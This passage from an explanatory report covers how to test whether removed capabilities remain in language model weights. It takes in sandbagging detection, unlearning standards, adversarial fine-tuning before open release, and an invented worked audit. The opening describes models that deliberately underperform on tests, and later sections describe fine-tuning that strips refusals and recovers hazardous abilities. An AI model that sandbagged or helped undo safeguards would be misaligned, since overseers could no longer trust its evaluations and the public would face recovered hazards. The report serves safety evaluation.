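The team then got 80 more person-hours and permission to train the models. Cedar's scores rose sharply after the team trained it on a single correct demonstration of a test question, and the team raised its estimate of the probability that Cedar was sandbagging from 25% to 96%. The team ran out of time to try this on every model and task, and finished with only two of the five right. Analysis after the game showed that training on one correct demonstration of the right task brought out the full ability of both sandbagging models. Demonstrations of other tasks didn't work, and neither did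 training the models not to refuse.

The same training sometimes raised the honest models' scores too, so a rise was only weak evidence of sandbagging. One example might teach a model only the expected answer format. The blue team could try the same demonstration on a weaker model that it knew to be honest, but it had no model that had never been taught the capability.

The rules also barred the red team from using an honest model that scored more than five percentage points below the model it was made from. Taylor and colleagues say they had no reliable way to verify that a model had genuinely lost an ability, so they had to assume a larger drop might be sandbagging. The results come from one blue team and a few models, and models locked with a password may be easier to unlock than models that sandbag for other reasons.

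How much certainty a developer needs depends on how bad each error would be. If wrongly releasing a model would be *k* times as bad as wrongly holding it back, the developer should hold it back whenever the chance of suppression exceeds 1 ÷ (1 + *k*). For an open release with *k* = 50, the limit is 2.0%, so a model with a 2.3% chance of suppression should stay unreleased. For a hosted model that the developer can withdraw within an hour, *k* might be 5. The limit is then 17%, well above 2.3%, so the developer could release the same model.

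### Three standards of proof

The strictest standard is equivalence to a never-taught model. Yoon and colleagues give a common formal version, which requires that for every possible test result *S*,

Pr[treated model gives *S*] ≤ e^ε × Pr[never-taught model gives *S*] + δ,

and the same with the two models exchanged. With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0, a test that flags 5% of never-taught models can flag at most 5.5% of treated ones.

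The best argument for this standard is that it covers every test, including tests nobody has invented yet. It also covers abilities that the model derived from the forgotten data. Yoon and colleagues give the example of a model trained on mathematical reasoning data that its developer had no right to use. If the model stops answering the questions in that data but still reasons better because of them, the data's influence remains. However, the probabilities refer to all the models that training could have produced, so an evaluator with three or four retrained models can find a violation but can't confirm that there is none.

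A second standard sets the minimum resources an attacker should need to recover what was removed, measured in units that matter to the attacker. *A Few Steps Further* (2026) counts an attack as successful only if the model complies with harmful requests and keeps its general ability. This is sensible because a model that can recite a protocol it was trained to forget, but can't answer a follow-up question, is of little use.

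The weakness of this standard is that recovering the behaviour tends to take less work when someone other than the defence's developer attempts it. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) reports that developers often claim resistance to fine-tuning on thousands or tens of thousands of examples, but that the best defences have withstood only several hundred steps when another team attacked them. Even thousands of steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. Once one capable group recovers the behaviour and publishes the modified weights, everyone else can download them. For an open release, the relevant cost is therefore what the best-equipped group willing to do this would have to pay, not what an average user could afford.

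The third standard is clean behaviour backed by monitoring and restricted access. Its main advantage is that the developer can correct mistakes. When OpenAI found in April 2025 that an update had made GPT-4o excessively flattering, it went back to the previous version. This standard also takes little work to meet, and nobody has to determine what the weights contain. But it fails if somebody steals the weights, and it works only as long as the provider keeps monitoring.

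The choice between these standards should depend mainly on who can get the weights and whether the developer can reverse the decision:

| Use of the model | Can the developer reverse it? | Reasonable standard |
|---|---|---|
| Hosted, no customer training | Yes | Clean behaviour under hostile prompting, with monitoring |
| Hosted, with fine-tuning | Yes, though customers may already have misused it | Recovery costs more training than the service allows |
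| Weights shared with vetted partners | Only if no partner leaks them | Recovery cost high for a skilled team |
| Weights published | No | No closer to the behaviour than a never-taught model, and a high recovery cost |

*LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* instead bases the standard on the type of material. It accepts suppression for copyrighted text but requires true forgetting for hazardous knowledge and backdoors, regardless of what access people have to the model. That seems too strict for a hosted model with well-protected weights. But the type of material does affect how much harm a mistake could do. A developer might accept a 2% chance that the weights still contain a novel, but not the same chance that they still contain instructions that help make a pathogen.

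Open release needs the strongest evidence because nobody can recall the copies. Casper and colleagues put downloads of OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b at more than 3 million a month. Published weights can also endanger a developer's other models, because attackers may use the weights to find flaws in similar closed models (*International AI Safety Report 2026*, 2026).

### What developers and governments ask for

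*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI researchers fine-tuned the larger gpt-oss model to be as dangerous as they could make it before its release in August 2025. They assumed an attacker with machine-learning expertise, suitable data and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but without the means to train such a model from scratch. They first used reinforcement learning to reward the model for complying with harmful requests, which reduced refusals almost to zero without harming its abilities. They then trained it to solve biology problems using a web browser and, separately, to solve hacking challenges.

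The released version scored zero on one of the biology tests because it refused to answer, while the fine-tuned version beat the human experts. A tester who examined only the released version would have badly underestimated what the weights could do. The fine-tuned model still did worse than experts at finding errors in laboratory protocols. On all but one of OpenAI's own biology tests, it did worse than o3, a closed model that OpenAI had rated below its "High" risk level. A model reaches that level in biology if it can meaningfully help novices create known biological threats. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that the fine-tuned versions did not reach High in biology, chemistry or cybersecurity.

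Wallace and colleagues also found that existing open models already came close to gpt-oss on most biology tests. They hadn't fine-tuned those models, so they probably overestimated how much gpt-oss added to the danger. Before training gpt-oss, OpenAI had roughly halved the amount of text from several biology datasets, but the model still did about as well on biology as o4-mini, which was trained without that reduction. Halving the examples may have made little difference to what the model learned.

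Few other developers have published tests like this. Casper and colleagues knew of no other leading open-weight model whose developer had reported adversarial fine-tuning before release. Thinking Machines has since done so for two models, Inkling and Inkling-Small. In *A Safe Path to Open Weights*, the company says it trained versions that comply with harmful requests and found them no more dangerous than existing open models. This was a weaker test than OpenAI's, because the company describes removing refusals but not training the models to be better at biology or hacking. Both companies mainly asked how much danger a release would add to what people could already download, so a model could pass without anything having been removed from it.

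The Chinese developer Z.AI released its GLM-5.3 model in stages in 2026. Vetted security partners tested it first, then the company widened access, and it published the weights last. eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* quotes Gabriel Wagner, a researcher at Concordia AI, who believed this was the first time a Chinese lab had publicly given safety as a reason for delaying the release of weights.

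Concordia AI and Z.AI later published the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* by Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026). It says worst-case tests with adversarial fine-tuning are a necessary step before open release. It reserves full release for models whose risk stays broadly acceptable even after malicious fine-tuning. If the risk is tolerable only with safeguards, the developer should restrict or stage the release. Of these documents, the framework comes closest to a standard for removal claims, but it is voluntary and doesn't specify how many updates a safeguard should survive.

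*Beyond the Binary* (2026) reviewed the approaches of the European Union, the United States, China and the United Kingdom, and found no commonly adopted standard for deciding when a developer may release an advanced model openly. An American executive order of June 2, 2026 directs agencies to adopt a framework for reviewing models before release, but participation is voluntary. Tse and colleagues cite China's standards committee TC260, which recommends clearer rules on risk disclosure, prohibited uses and security obligations for open models.

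Official tests also do not always include tampering with the model. CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, measured how well GLM-5.2 resists jailbreak prompts, and noted that people who run the model themselves can get around its safeguards. None of these sources describes a legal duty to prove that a capability has been removed from a model's weights, and for now a developer that claims removal largely chooses its own standard of proof.

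### A worked audit

Suppose a company finds that its 8-billion-parameter model learned hazardous laboratory methods late in training from a batch of documents. The company applies unlearning to remove this knowledge and hires an outside evaluator. The company and all figures in this example are invented.

The company wants clearance to host the model, offer customers up to 200 updates of fine-tuning, and publish the weights. It still has the checkpoint from before training on the documents began, so it builds three never-taught models by repeating the last stage of training without the documents. The evaluator writes four-choice questions on 1,600 independent facts from the documents and randomly assigns 600 of the facts to retraining (T) and 1,000 to testing (V).

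The evaluator sets the pass mark before seeing the treated model. On every test with V, the upper end of the 95% confidence interval for the treated model's lead over the average never-taught model must be below 10 percentage points. With 1,000 questions, sampling error is about 4 points either way. With the 157 questions that Deeb and Roger used for each split, it would be about 10 points, so even a perfect removal would fail about half the time.

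The evaluator checks the controls first. The original model answers 82% of the questions in V correctly and the never-taught models average 26%, so the questions measure what the documents taught. The evaluator also trains a copy of the original to refuse such questions, which suppresses the knowledge without removing it. After 200 updates on T, this copy scores 76%, so 200 updates are enough to expose at least that kind of suppression.

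The treated model then gets these results:

| Test on V | Never-taught models | Treated model | Upper end of the lead | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary questions | 26% | 27% | 5 points | Pass |
| Optimised prefix, found using T | 28% | 31% | 7 points | Pass |
| 200 updates on harmless text | 27% | 30% | 7 points | Pass |
| 200 updates on T | 28% | 32% | 8 points | Pass |
| 4-bit quantisation | 27% | 34% | 11 points | Not cleared |
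| 20,000 updates on T | 33% | 58% | 29 points | Fail |

Each retraining figure comes from the setting that recovered the most, out of six learning rates with both full fine-tuning and low-rank adapters.

Three further tests don't use V. The treated model reveals none of the forgotten facts in 3,000 varied written requests, which by the rule of three puts the rate below 0.1%, the limit set in advance. Its score on a general exam falls by 0.8 points, within the 2 points the plan allowed. It also learns 100 newly invented facts as quickly as the never-taught models do, so general damage or resistance to training doesn't explain its slow relearning.

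The 4-bit version's lead is 7 points, with an interval from 3 to 11, so some knowledge probably returned, but the amount could be above or below the 10-point limit. If the lead stayed at 7 points, the evaluator would need about 1,800 questions to bring the interval's upper end below 10. The evaluator shouldn't raise the limit to 12 after seeing the result.

The failure after 20,000 updates is clear. The original model scores 85% after the same retraining, so the corrected recovery is (58 − 33) ÷ (85 − 33) = 48%. The evaluator writes:

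> At full precision, the treated model scored less than 10 percentage points above the never-taught models under the prompts tested and after up to 200 fine-tuning updates with the listed methods. After 20,000 updates on related facts, it recovered about half of the lost accuracy, so some of the knowledge remains in the weights. The 4-bit version has not been cleared. These results support hosting the model at full precision with fine-tuning limited to 200 updates, but not publishing the weights or describing the knowledge as removed.

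The company must also make sure that a customer can't get around the limit by running several jobs of 200 updates in a row.

### When to test again

The verdict applies only to the exact weights and uses that the evaluator tested. Tse and colleagues recommend retesting the affected parts after any material change to the training data, later training methods, architecture, tools or type of release. *TamperBench* (2026) notes that even harmless fine-tuning can weaken safeguards, so an update needs testing even if it had nothing to do with laboratory methods. Merging the model with another, pruning it, compressing it or carrying out another deletion request also changes the weights.

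Some events call for a retest even if the weights stay the same. If the company adds a search tool, the model could look up the facts that were removed, so the company would have to test the whole system. A stronger published attack could invalidate the results of earlier prompt or relapse tests. Theft of a hosted model's weights would give the thieves the same access they would have to an open-weight model.

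The company should keep the never-taught models and apply every later change to them as well. Suppose it merges the treated model with a medical one six months later, and the score on ordinary questions rises from 27% to 44%. The never-taught models average 39% after the same merge, so most of the rise came from the medical model rather than from a relapse. The treated model's lead over them is 5 points, with an upper end of about 9, so it passes this test. The company also has to repeat the relapse tests, because the merge may have made the remaining knowledge easier to recover.
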